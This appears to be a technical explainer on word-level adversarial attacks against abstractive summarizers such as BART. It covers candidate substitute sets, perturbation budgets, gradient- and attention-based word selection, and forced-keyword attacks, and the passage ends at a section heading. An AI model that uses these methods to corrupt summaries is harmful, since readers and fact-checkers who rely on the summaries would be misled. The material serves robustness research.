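# Word-level adversarial attacks on abstractive summarization models: how candidate sets and perturbation budgets shape attack success

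## What is a word-level attack on a summarizer, and what do the candidate set and the budget limit?

A word-level adversarial attack on a summarization model replaces a few words of a document so that the model writes a worse summary. The altered document should still mean the same to a human reader, because otherwise a different summary would be correct. *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2023) reports a case from Gigaword, a dataset of short news texts. A judge had the September 11 conspirator Zacarias Moussaoui removed from court after he repeatedly rejected his court-appointed "defense attorney", and the model summarized this as "moussaoui removed from court after rejecting defense attorneys". After the researchers replaced "attorney" with "barrister", the model wrote "moussaoui removed from court after rejecting defense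 barris".

Another of their cases did more damage than one broken word. The attack replaced "government" with "party" in a sentence about Barack Obama asking voters to support his government's economic policies, and the new summary said he was urging voters to back "gop economic policies", meaning those of the opposing Republican Party. It is debatable whether "party" is a fair substitute for "government" here. An attack that has more substitutes to choose from, or is allowed to change more words, has more ways to spoil the summary but also more ways to change the document's meaning.

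### How a summarizer reads and writes

An abstractive summarizer writes a summary in its own words, while an extractive one copies whole sentences from the document. In *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) classify the older algorithms TextRank and LexRank as extractive and the neural models BART, T5 and PEGASUS as abstractive.

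BART, which wrote the summaries above, is a sequence-to-sequence model. Its encoder turns each part of the document into a vector (a list of numbers), and its decoder writes the summary from these vectors. According to *BART* (2019), the encoder is bidirectional, so the vector for a word depends on the words before and after it. The decoder works from left to right and at every step uses the encoder's vectors through cross-attention, which weights the parts of the input. Replacing a single word can therefore change the vectors of its neighbours and, through them, any part of the summary. The decoder also takes its own earlier output as input, as *Multimodal Abstractive Summarization of Instructional Videos with Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains for the same architecture, so an early error can affect everything after it.

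These models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BART's tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. "Barris" looks like a word that the decoder started assembling from pieces but didn't finish.

### How researchers score a summary

A model's summary is usually compared with a reference, a summary that a human wrote. ROUGE measures how many words the two share. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. If the first Moussaoui summary were the reference, the second would share seven of its eight words, for a ROUGE-1 of 0.875, and six of its seven word pairs, for a ROUGE-2 of about 0.857 (papers usually multiply these by 100). The scores would be the same whether the second summary's last word were "lawyers", which is right, or "judges", which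 is wrong.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore, a measure that gives credit for related words. A language model turns each token of both texts into a vector that depends on its context. BERTScore pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, averages the similarities separately over the reference and the summary, and combines the two averages. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and two older measures wrongly score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars".

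Raw BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow range, so a small drop can matter more than it appears to. On attacked Gigaword texts, the five summarizers that Chen and colleagues compared scored between 35.23 and 38.15 in ROUGE-1 but only between 87.33 and 88.90 in BERTScore.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Call the document x, its reference summary y and the parameters of the victim model (the model under attack) θ. At each step the decoder gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in y gives P(y | x; θ), the probability that the model would write exactly that summary. The attack looks for an altered document x̂ that makes this probability as small as possible. In the formulation of Chen and colleagues, with the limit written as b, it solves

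$$\max_{\hat{x}} \; -\log P(y \mid \hat{x};\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x,\hat{x}) \le b$$

where d(x, x̂) is the number of words that differ between the two documents. The logarithm turns the product of probabilities into a sum, and the minus sign makes an improbable reference count as a high value.

Maximizing this objective only lowers the probability of the reference y, so in principle the model could still produce an equally good summary in other words. The negative logarithm also grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so an attack can score well by making one token of the reference nearly impossible and leaving the rest unchanged.

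In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) attacked translation models by maximising a different quantity, the sum of log(1 − p) over the reference tokens, where p is the probability of a token given the correct tokens before it. A token that the model already gets wrong can add almost nothing more to this sum, so the attack gains more from tokens that the model still gets right.

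### Four separate limits

A working attack has more limits than the one in the formula. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) set four for attacks on text classifiers, models that assign a text to a category. All four also make sense for summarizers.

The candidate set is the set of words that an attack may substitute for a given word, and the candidate number, K, is its size. Li and colleagues allowed 50 candidates, and Chen and colleagues allowed 10. Michel and colleagues compared a version of their attack with 10 candidates per word against one that could use any word in the vocabulary, which was about 40,000 words for their word-based translation models.

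The perturbation budget, b, is the largest number of words that an attack may change. Researchers often state it as a share of the document, so the number of words it allows depends on the document's length. Li and colleagues allowed 30% of the words in news items that averaged 44 words, or about 13 words, and 10% in film reviews that averaged 208, or about 20. Chen and colleagues changed only one word in a Gigaword text and only 5% of the tokens in articles from CNN/DailyMail, a dataset of news stories that average 700 words, or roughly 35 words per article.

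A similarity threshold applies to the whole document. Li and colleagues ran the original and altered texts through the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a text into a single vector, and rejected the altered text if the cosine similarity of the vectors fell below 0.84. Such a threshold can catch substitutions that look harmless individually but together change the text too much. Chen and colleagues did not include a similarity threshold in their objective. They removed antonyms from the candidates, left the names of people and places unchanged, and measured similarity afterwards.

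The query budget is the largest number of times that an attack may run the victim model. It limits black-box attacks most, because they have access only to the model's outputs and must run the model to measure a substitution's effect. A white-box attack can use the model's gradients, which estimate how the objective would respond to a change in each input word, to rank many substitutes without testing each one. Li and colleagues set the query budget at K times the length of the text. With K = 50, this allows 2,200 runs for an average news item and 10,400 for an average film review.

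In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) complain that new attacks on classifiers often introduce a new search method and loosen the constraints at the same time. A higher success rate may then come from the method or merely from the larger set of permitted texts. The same caution applies when comparing two summarizer attacks with different K or b.

### How many altered documents there are

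The candidate number and the budget together fix how many altered documents an attack could choose from. To change exactly j words, it picks j positions out of n and then one of K candidates at each. Adding up over every permitted number of changes gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{b} \binom{n}{j} K^{j}$$

If an attack can change one word in a 70-word text and has ten candidates for each word, it can produce 70 × 10 = 700 altered texts. With ten candidates per word and up to 35 changes in a 700-word article, it can produce about 10⁹⁴.

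| Words (n) | Candidates per word (K) | Budget (b) | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 1 | 700 |
| 70 | 10 | 2 | 242,200 |
| 700 | 10 | 1 | 7,000 |
| 700 | 10 | 35 | about 1.6 × 10⁹⁴ |
| 700 | 20 | 35 | about 5 × 10¹⁰⁴ |
| 700 | 10 | 70 | about 3 × 10¹⁶⁷ |

Doubling the number of candidates doubles the count at a budget of one, but multiplies it by more than ten billion at a budget of 35, because the extra candidates are available at every changed position. Doubling the budget increases the count far more than doubling the number of candidates does. With no limit on the number of changed words, the sum becomes (K + 1)ⁿ − 1, the count Yoo and colleagues give for synonym attacks in general.

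These counts include every document that K and b permit. A similarity threshold removes some of them, and the query budget limits how many of the rest an attack can test. No attacker can test 10⁹⁴ documents, so attacks search greedily, choosing one substitution and keeping it before moving on to the next. A greedy attack that visits each word at most once tries at most K × n substitutions, or 7,000 for the long article. However, it can miss a pair of substitutions that do harm only together. Michel and colleagues accept this limitation and cite earlier work in which greedy search performed well enough.

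For the short texts, an attacker could run the summarizer on all 700 versions and keep the worst result, so a greedy search is not necessary. SummAttacker, the attack of Chen and colleagues, picks one word first and then compares only that word's ten candidates. Its results at a budget of one are therefore a lower bound on the harm that the worst of the 700 changes would do. The figure of 700 also depends on Chen and colleagues' statement that Gigaword texts have 70 words. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) measured an average of 30.1 words in their sample of the same dataset, and the Moussaoui sentence has 24. At those lengths, one changed word is 3 or 4% of the text, not the 1% that Chen and colleagues state.

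### What counts as a successful attack

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the model assigns the wrong label while the text stays similar enough to the original. Success is harder to define for a summarizer because a document has many acceptable summaries, and a changed summary may be as good as the old one. Cheng and colleagues set aside "any change in the output" as a criterion because their method could meet it practically every time, and the changed word might be only "the" or "a". Researchers have used several stricter definitions, which do not measure the same thing.

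The most common measure of attack success is a fall in score. Chen and colleagues compare ROUGE and BERTScore before and after the attack, averaged over a test set. This measures how much damage the attack does, but calculating a "success rate" also requires a cut-off. ROUGE has the further weakness that a harmless rewording lowers the score just as an error does.

Cheng and colleagues count an attack as successful if the new output differs from the old one at every position. Reordering the words can meet this criterion without changing the meaning. For example, one of their original summaries is "floods on yangtze river continue". The summary "yangtze river floods continue" would differ from it at every position but mean the same.

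Under their other definition, the forced keyword, the attacker picks words in advance and succeeds only if all of them appear in the summary. With the target "police arrest", a summary about North Korea entering a fourth winter of food shortages became "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages". The attacker clearly controlled this output, but did so by replacing "korea" with "detectives" and "entering" with "apprehended" in the input. The summarizer was therefore following its input fairly closely, and no reader would take the altered sentence for the original.

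Thota and Nilizadeh alter the opening sentences of the first document in a set and count a success if those sentences are missing from the summary. An attacker could realistically want this, for example to keep a false story out of the summaries that fact-checkers read. The success rate doesn't exclude sentences that the model would have left out anyway, so it needs to be compared with the rate at which the model omits the same sentences from unaltered documents.

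None of these four definitions takes the source document into account. For translation, Michel and colleagues do so by adding the similarity between the original and altered inputs to the relative fall in output quality. The attack succeeds if the sum exceeds 1, which means it has harmed the output more than the input. For example, if the input similarity is 0.8 and the output score falls from 0.40 to 0.30, a relative loss of 0.25, the sum is 1.05 and the attack succeeds.

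Some tests called "adversarial" instead require the summary to change. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) replaces terms in radiology reports with ones that have a different meaning, such as "substantial" with "small", at three levels of intensity. A summarizer that keeps the old wording fails.

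## Where do the substitute words come from, and how many are real synonyms?

Attacks build a word's candidate list from a thesaurus, word vectors, a language model, or a dictionary of basic units of meaning. Most evidence on how good these lists are comes from attacks on classifiers. However, none of these methods requires access to the victim model, so an attack on a summarizer could use the same lists.

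In the news headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight", a reader would accept "fixes" or "announces" in place of "sets". Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, list the 30 candidates that each of three methods finds for "sets", and the three lists have little in common.

### WordNet synonyms

WordNet is a lexical database that groups English words by sense, so a word with several senses belongs to several groups of synonyms. PWWS, a 2019 attack on text classifiers, takes the synonyms from all of a word's groups. For "sets", these include "determines" and "defines", but also "congeals", from the sense in which jelly sets.

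The typical failure is therefore a synonym for the wrong sense of the word. Chiang and Lee point out that in the film review "I highly recommend it", WordNet's only synonym for the intended sense of "recommend" is "commend". PWWS also accepts "urge" and "advocate", which belong to another sense. In a news item about the poisoning of the Ukrainian politician Viktor Yushchenko, PWWS replaced "blood" with "lineage", so the sentence described a scientist who had analyzed his lineage.

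WordNet's lists are also short. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) reports averages of 3.1 to 3.6 WordNet substitutes per word on three datasets. Many words, including most proper nouns, have none.

### Neighbours in a counter-fitted space

An embedding space gives every word a vector, and words that occur in similar contexts end up close together. An attack can take a word's K nearest neighbours as its candidates, but these often include antonyms, because words like "good" and "bad" occur in very similar contexts. Counter-fitting corrects for this by adjusting the learned vectors to move known synonyms closer together and known antonyms further apart.

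Counter-fitting gives each word a single vector for all its senses. The neighbours of "sets" include "defines", "establishes" and "determines", but also "gambling", "toys" and the French word "jeu", presumably because "set" is also a term in games. In *BAE*, Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) note that a method that ignores context may, for example, replace "poor" with "broke" in "The restaurant service was poor".

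A word has the same neighbours in every document, so an attack can save time by computing them in advance. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) does this, storing the nearest neighbours of each word.

K, the maximum number of neighbours an attack considers for each word, can be much higher than the number of substitutes left after filtering. An attack by Alzantot and colleagues from 2018 takes at most eight neighbours, drops those beyond a certain distance, and uses a language model to reject substitutes that make the text too improbable. When Zang and colleagues ran it with its recommended settings, it had an average of only 3.3 to 3.4 substitutes per word. Two attacks with the same K may therefore have quite different numbers of words to choose from.

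### Infilling with a masked language model

An attack can take context into account by hiding the word and using a masked language model to fill the gap. Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, BAE, does this with BERT and takes the 50 most probable words. CLARE instead keeps every word with a predicted probability above 0.005, which comes to 42 words on average.

The model is not given the word it is replacing, so it selects words to fit the gap, and these may mean something else entirely. Garg and Ramakrishnan themselves note that BERT may produce "bad" as a substitute for "good" in "the food was good". In the spaceflight headline, the candidates for "sets" include "google", "facebook", "larsen" and "3rd", with only a handful of verbs, such as "announced" and "predicted".

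### Reconstruction from the unmasked sentence

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, leave the word in place. They run BERT on the complete sentence and take its K most probable words at each position, so the model's prediction can draw on the original word as well as on its neighbours. They explain the choice with the sentence "I like the cat": if the attack hides "cat", then "dog" fits just as well. Reconstruction is also cheaper, since a single run of BERT gives candidates for every word in the text, while infilling needs a new run for each hidden word. (Chiang and Lee attribute infilling to BERT-Attack and reconstruction to BAE, but the two original papers describe the reverse.)

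For "sets", reconstruction produces "announces", "establishes", "determines" and "declares", which are much better substitutes than those from infilling, but it also produces "lays", "records" and "of". The BERT-Attack paper acknowledges that some candidates are antonyms or unrelated to the original word.

Rare words need an extra step because BERT splits them into several tokens and predicts each one separately. With K predictions per token, a word of t tokens has Kᵗ possible combinations. When K = 48, that is 2,304 for two tokens and 110,592 for three. BERT-Attack ranks the combinations by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, and keeps the best K. Skipping these words weakens the attack. On Yelp reviews, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 7.1% when they were skipped and 5.1% when they were included.

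In SummAttacker, Chen and colleagues also leave the word visible, but take the predictions from BART.

### Substitutes with the same sememes

Linguists use the term sememe for the smallest unit of meaning. HowNet, a dictionary of more than 100,000 English and Chinese words, describes each sense of a word with labels from a list of about 2,000 sememes. Zang and colleagues allow one word to replace another if a sense of the first has exactly the same labels as a sense of the second. This gave them 11 to 14 substitutes per word on average, three to four times as many as WordNet.

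The methods give different substitutes for "pie" in a sentence about a woman who breaks a pie dish. WordNet has no synonym for the word. The attack of Alzantot and colleagues produces six candidates, including "tart" and "cake" but also "shoemaker". The sememe method produces 63, including "cake", "pizza", "cheese", "ham" and "popcorn".

Zang and colleagues regard many of these 63 as appropriate, which is reasonable because they attacked sentiment classifiers, and a review that mentions ham instead of pie is just as positive or negative. But a summary of the same text might well mention the pie, and then "ham" would be a factual change. An attack on a summarizer has to preserve what the document reports as well as its tone, so labels that many foods share are too coarse for it.

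### How many candidates are synonyms

Chiang and Lee used WordNet to classify both the swaps that attacks had made and whole candidate sets. Their main results come from attacks on a BERT classifier that sorts items from AG-News, a news dataset, into four topics.

The study first examined PWWS, which made 26,600 swaps in 4,140 successful attacks. An automatic tool picked the WordNet sense that each original word had in its sentence. Only 20.2% of the substitutes were synonyms of that sense, while 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense of the word. Another 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb, and most of these were ungrammatical. A second classification of the same swaps, in the study's appendix, has a separate category for words that are neither synonyms nor forms of the original, and it puts the share of matching-sense synonyms at 16.2%. For three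 other classifiers, that share is between 15.7% and 16.8%.

These percentages depend on the tool picking the right sense of each word. If it picks the wrong one, a good substitute can count as a mismatch and a bad one as a match. WordNet's senses can also be so close that a synonym of the "wrong" sense would still be acceptable to a reader. I would therefore not treat 20.2% as the exact share of acceptable swaps, although examples like "lineage" show that mismatches do occur.

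The second check covered candidate sets. For every word that TextFooler, an attack based on counter-fitted neighbours, had changed in the same news items, Chiang and Lee generated 30 candidates with each of three methods. The averages per set were:

| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted neighbours | Infilling | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, matching sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym, other sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
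| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

An average of 0.22 means at least 78% of the neighbour sets contained no synonym of the right sense. The same was true of at least 86% of the sets from reconstruction and at least 92% of those from infilling. Counter-fitting did remove the antonyms, as intended.

The low share of synonyms in the last row is partly due to the large K. If WordNet has only three or four synonyms for a typical word, as Zang and colleagues found on other datasets, even a perfect method would have to fill about 26 of the 30 places with words that aren't synonyms.

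Some words in the remainder are usable substitutes. In the spaceflight headline, "announces" is a good replacement for "sets", although WordNet does not list the two as synonyms. Chiang and Lee describe the remainder as mostly unrelated words, and many clearly are, such as "appliance" and "chore" as neighbours of "team". However, they treat a WordNet synonym as the minimum requirement for a valid swap, and they acknowledge that no human judges checked the remainder. The audit may therefore undercount acceptable substitutes, and it cannot show by how many.

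An attack uses only some of its candidates, and TextFooler did not favour the few that were synonyms. Of its swaps against the BERT news classifier, 0.8% were synonyms of the right sense, about the same as their share of the neighbour sets (0.22 out of 30, or 0.7%), and 90.9% fell into the remainder. For BAE, the figures were 0.9% and 89.4%. Results were similar on two film-review datasets, where 0.9% and 1.4% of TextFooler's swaps were synonyms of the right sense.

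All of these texts were classifier inputs. The same words would have the same candidate sets if the victim model were a summarizer, but an attack on a summarizer might change different words. SummAttacker also takes its candidates from BART, which the audit did not cover.

### What the filters remove

The table describes candidate sets before most filtering. Attacks usually discard some candidates before they try them on the victim model.

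A part-of-speech filter only allows substitutes with the same part of speech as the original word. It would cut the infilling list for "sets" down to a few verbs, removing "google" and "3rd". BAE and the sememe attack use such a filter, while TextFooler uses a looser version that lets nouns and verbs replace each other. The filter preserves grammar more than meaning, since it would let "bad" replace "good" because both are adjectives.

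BERT-Attack and SummAttacker remove stop words from the candidates. These are very common words, such as "of", "the" and "with", which language models often predict because they fit almost anywhere.

Both attacks also use dictionaries to remove antonyms, though BERT-Attack does so only for sentiment classification. This prevents the most obvious reversals of meaning, but antonyms made up at most one in 300 candidates in the audited sets. The filter does not remove words that differ in meaning without being opposites, such as "cat" and "dog". In one of BERT-Attack's examples, "Some rooms have balconies" became "Many rooms have balconies".

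SummAttacker's rule against changing the names of people and places protects words in the document instead of removing candidates. TextFooler has no such rule, and in one news item it changed arthritis patients in Singapore to bursitis patients in Malaysia. The rule would have prevented the change of country but not the change of diagnosis. It also would not have stopped TextFooler from changing the prize money in the spaceflight story from 10 million to 10 billion dollars.

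A substitute can pass all four filters and still change what a document reports. For example, "party" would pass them all as a replacement for "government" in the sentence about Obama. Similarity thresholds are meant to catch such cases, but Chiang and Lee found that the usual thresholds let many bad substitutes through.

### Fixed and recomputed candidate sets

When an attack changes several words, it also matters when it generates the candidates. BERT-Attack generates them once, from the original text, while BAE generates them for each word in turn, from the text as changed so far. If BAE has replaced one word badly, BERT's next predictions will fit the altered sentence, and the next substitute may move the text further from the original.

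A substitute is less likely to be a real synonym of the original word if an attack can replace the same word more than once. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, point out that the attack of Alzantot and colleagues allows this. It looks up neighbours of the current word, not the original, so it can move from a word to its neighbour and then to that neighbour's neighbour. Each step may change the meaning only slightly while the total change is large, which Jia and colleagues call semantic drift.

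They grouped words in a 50,000-word vocabulary whenever a chain of neighbours connected them. One group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Counter-fitting keeps "good" and "bad" from being direct neighbours, but an attack that moved from neighbour to neighbour enough times could still get from one to the other. The group marks the outer limit of this drift, and a real attack would rarely go that far.

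The perturbation budget does not prevent this, because a word replaced five times still counts as one change. The formula for the number of possible documents also fails, because it assumes that each position has the same K candidates throughout. When an attack recomputes the candidate sets, one substitution can make others available or unavailable, so the documents it can reach depend on the order of the changes.

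Jia and colleagues avoid both problems by fixing the candidates in advance. They take the neighbours of each original word and forbid a second replacement at the same position. They also check each candidate w′ for the word xᵢ with a language model, using up to six original words on either side:

$$\log P(x_{i-6},\ldots,w',\ldots,x_{i+6}) \;\ge\; \log P(x_{i-6},\ldots,x_i,\ldots,x_{i+6}) - 5$$

If the logarithms are natural, a substitute may make the passage up to about 148 times less probable (e⁵) and still be allowed.

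Fixed sets also have drawbacks. The check tests each candidate alongside the original neighbouring words, so two substitutes that pass separately may not fit together. Even a single substitute can stray too far from the original word's meaning. In the altered film reviews that Jia and colleagues print, "It's not the worst movie I ever saw" became "It's not the toughest movie I ever saw", and "saw this in theaters so many times" became "watched this in theatres too many time".

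Fixed and recomputed candidate sets are the same when an attack changes only one word, and changes it once, as SummAttacker does on Gigaword. The choice between them could matter considerably for a CNN/DailyMail article, where the budget allows about 35 changes.

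## How does an attack decide which word to change and which substitute to use?

SummAttacker chooses one word to change before it compares any substitutes. Other white-box attacks compare substitutes at every position in the document. Black-box attacks have no access to gradients, so they delete words and rerun the model to find out which ones matter. The selection method affects how much harm an attack can do with the same candidates and budget, and it largely determines how much computation the attack needs.

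### Choosing the word by attention

SummAttacker chooses the word from the cross-attention weights in BART's decoder. When the decoder writes token t of the summary, it computes a query vector qₜ and compares it with a key vector uⱼ for every token j of the document. The weight of token j is

$$a_{t,j}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot u_j/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_{i}\exp(q_t\cdot u_i/\sqrt{m})}$$

where m is the number of entries in each vector. The weights at each step add up to 1, and the decoder takes more information from tokens with higher weights.

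Chen and colleagues find the token with the highest weight over all decoding steps and attack the word that contains it. If this is meant literally, a single step can decide the choice. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.6 at one step and 0 at three others, while a second token has 0.3 at all four. The attack would choose the first, although the second has twice the total weight. Each of BART's 12 decoder layers also has its own weights, and Chen and colleagues do not specify which layer they use.

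SummAttacker leaves names unchanged, so in the courtroom example it could replace "attorney" but not "Moussaoui", even if "Moussaoui" had the highest weight.

Replacing a word with a high attention weight may do little damage if the substitute's vectors are close to those of the original word, because the decoder then receives almost the same information. In one published case, SummAttacker replaced "spokesman" with "spokesperson" in a sentence about the health of the Philippine president, although the reference summary does not mention a spokesman. The attention rule also ignores the candidates, so it may choose a word with ten harmless substitutes over one with a very damaging substitute.

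For CNN/DailyMail articles, the attack has to choose about 35 words, but Chen and colleagues describe only how it chooses a single word. They do not say whether they took the words with the next-highest weights, which would be the obvious extension, or whether they recomputed the weights and gradients after each substitution.

### Choosing the substitute by gradient

After choosing a word to replace, SummAttacker takes BART's K most probable predictions at that position as candidate substitutes. If the word has several tokens, it ranks combinations of predictions by perplexity, as BERT-Attack does. Choosing one of K predictions for each of c tokens gives Kᶜ combinations, but Chen and colleagues give the number as c × K. For two tokens and K = 10, that is 20 combinations instead of 100. Either SummAttacker tries only some of the combinations or the paper's count is wrong.

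After removing stop words and antonyms, the attack compares the remaining candidates with a gradient. Let e(w) be the embedding of a word w, the vector that the model looks up when it reads the word. For the chosen word wᵢ and its candidate set Cᵢ, SummAttacker computes

$$g_i=\nabla_{e(w_i)}\log P(y\mid x;\theta)$$

$$w_i'=\arg\max_{w\in C_i}\;\cos\big(e(w)-e(w_i),\,-g_i\big)$$

A small shift of the word's embedding raises the probability of the reference summary fastest along the gradient gᵢ and lowers it fastest along −gᵢ. Replacing wᵢ with w shifts the embedding by e(w) − e(wᵢ), so the attack chooses the candidate whose shift is closest in direction to −gᵢ.

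The formula requires the reference summary y. Researchers have one for every document in a test set, but someone attacking a deployed summarizer would rarely have a human-written summary of the document. The attacker could instead use the model's own summary of the unaltered document.

The cosine rule comes from machine translation. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, used it to make training examples for translation models, with the ten most probable words from a bidirectional language model as candidates. They chose the words to replace at random, 25% of each source sentence in most experiments, so choosing the source word by attention is SummAttacker's addition.

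### Direction or estimated damage

Cosine similarity ignores how far a substitute moves the embedding. The following toy case has embeddings with only two entries and assumes that −gᵢ is (2, 0):

| Shift in the embedding | Cosine with (2, 0) | Dot product with (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 1 | 0.2 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.89 | 2 |

SummAttacker would choose the first candidate because its shift points in exactly the right direction. But the shift is tiny, and the second candidate probably does more harm. The dot product estimates this harm directly:

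$$-\log P(y\mid\hat{x};\theta)\;\approx\;-\log P(y\mid x;\theta)+\big(e(w)-e(w_i)\big)\cdot(-g_i)$$

This first-order estimate treats the objective as linear near the original word. By this estimate, the first candidate lowers the probability of the reference to e⁻⁰·², or 82%, of its original value, and the second lowers it to e⁻², or 14%. The cosine equals the dot product divided by the product of the lengths of the shift and the gradient. Since the gradient is the same for every candidate of a given word, SummAttacker in effect ranks its candidates by estimated damage divided by the length of the shift.

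Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced the estimate as a way to attack text classifiers, mainly by changing single characters. They represent each symbol as a list with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. Replacing symbol a with symbol b takes away the 1 at a and adds a 1 at b, so the estimated change in the model's loss J is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

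For a model that looks up embeddings in a table, this difference equals the dot product of the embedding shift and the gradient. One forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, are enough to estimate the effect of every possible replacement.

Michel and colleagues apply the same estimate to translation models, and search over positions and substitutes together:

$$\arg\max_{i,\,w}\;\big(e(w)-e(w_i)\big)\cdot\nabla_{e(w_i)}\mathcal{L}_{adv}$$

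Here 𝓛ₐdᵥ is the quantity the attack is designed to increase. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every word in the document. With ten candidates per word, the attack can estimate the effect of all 7,000 single substitutions in a 700-word article without running the model again. This avoids a problem with SummAttacker, which chooses a word before checking whether it has a good substitute.

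The dot product tends to favour long shifts, and the straight-line estimate becomes less reliable the further a substitute is from the original. Michel and colleagues give this as one reason to restrict the candidates to a word's ten nearest neighbours. SummAttacker's candidates have no such restriction, because words to which BART assigns high probability in the same position can be far apart in the embedding space. Cosine does not favour longer shifts, but it can choose a substitute that is too close to the original to have any effect.

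Chen and colleagues do not compare the two rules, so it is unclear how often they would disagree on real documents. With K = 10, an attack can avoid choosing between them by running the model on all ten altered documents and calculating the actual probability of the reference for each, which takes only ten forward passes per word.

A further difficulty arises when the original word is one token and its substitute is two, because the new document has an extra token and there is no single shift from the old embedding to the new one. Michel and colleagues note that a substitution can change how the text splits into tokens, but they leave the problem for later work. Chen and colleagues do not explain which embedding they use for a word of several tokens.

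When an attack makes several changes, it can recompute the gradient after each one. Ebrahimi and colleagues score a sequence of three changes by adding an estimate for each change, computed on the text with the earlier changes already made. They use beam search, which keeps several of the best partial sequences at each step, while greedy search keeps only one. To save time when generating training examples, they instead use the first gradient to choose all the changes and apply them at once. This misses interactions between the changes. For example, two substitutions that each look damaging may break the same part of the output, so the second adds little.

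Good selection cannot make up for a lack of candidates. Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested their method on a word-based sentiment classifier, requiring each substitute to have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. With one or two changes, they could create adversarial examples for only 41 texts, or 2% of those the model had classified correctly.

### Searching all positions together

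Cheng and colleagues designed Seq2Sick to consider every position at once. They objected to greedy attacks because the number of options at each step grows with the length of the text. They attacked LSTM summarizers, an older kind of sequence-to-sequence model that reads a text one word at a time.

Seq2Sick gives each word of the document a shift δᵢ, which starts at zero, and adjusts all the shifts together. If xᵢ is the embedding of word i and W is the set of embeddings for the whole input vocabulary, the attack solves

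$$\min_{\delta}\; L(X+\delta)+\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2+\lambda_2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{w\in W}\lVert x_i+\delta_i-w\rVert_2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_i+\delta_i\in W\quad\text{for every } i$$

The loss L is low when the attack has achieved its goal. The second term penalizes changes to the document, and the third penalizes distance from real words. The constraint requires every shifted embedding to belong to a word in the vocabulary, but not necessarily a synonym, so the candidate set is the entire vocabulary. In one example, the attack replaced "asia" with "lynn" in a sentence about Asia's leaders.

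#### Two losses

The first goal is a summary that differs from the original at every position. At each position t, the model gives every word v in its vocabulary a score zₜ(v) and, in the simplest form of decoding, writes the word with the highest one. If sₜ is the word in the original summary, the loss is

$$L_{\text{non-overlap}}=\sum_{t}\max\Big\{-\epsilon,\;z_t(s_t)-\max_{v\neq s_t}z_t(v)\Big\}$$

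Suppose the original word scores 5 and the highest-scoring alternative scores 3. The position then adds 2 to the loss, and the attack can reduce this by narrowing the gap. Unlike SummAttacker's objective, this loss has a minimum at each position. Once the alternative leads by the margin ε, the position contributes −ε, and widening the lead doesn't reduce the loss further.

The second goal is to make chosen target words τ₁, …, τᵣ appear in the summary:

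$$L_{\text{keyword}}=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\min_{t}\;m_t\Big(\max\Big\{-\epsilon,\;\max_{v\neq\tau_j}z_t(v)-z_t(\tau_j)\Big\}\Big)$$

The minimum over t lets each target word appear wherever it is easiest to place. Without the masking function mₜ, the attack might push "police" and "arrest" toward the same position, where only one of them can appear. The mask makes the loss at a position infinite once a target word has the highest score there, so the attack has to place the others elsewhere. As printed, the formula would also push a word that already has a position to appear a second time, but the accompanying text makes clear that the mask is for the remaining words.

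#### From shifted vectors to real words

Gradients can move an embedding to any point in the space, but most points do not correspond to a word. Cheng and colleagues tried optimizing freely and replacing each vector with the nearest word at the end. This failed on all 100 Gigaword texts they tested with target words, because the nearest word was often too far from the point the attack had found.

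Seq2Sick uses projected gradient descent instead. At each step it moves the embeddings in the direction that lowers the loss and then replaces each one with the nearest word in the vocabulary. (The published pseudocode adds the gradient where it should subtract it, which would raise the loss.)

The step size affects which substitute the attack finds. In the toy case above, with the penalties left out, a step of 0.02 times (2, 0) moves the embedding to (0.04, 0), which is still nearest to the original word, so the word doesn't change. A step of 0.1 times (2, 0) reaches (0.2, 0), which is nearest to the first candidate, and a step of 0.5 times (2, 0) reaches (1, 0), which is nearest to the second. If the steps are too small, the attack keeps returning to the original document.

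The third term of the objective is meant to help with this problem by pulling the embeddings away from empty regions before each replacement. It is zero for any document made of real words, so it doesn't affect which final document is best.

#### A penalty in place of a budget

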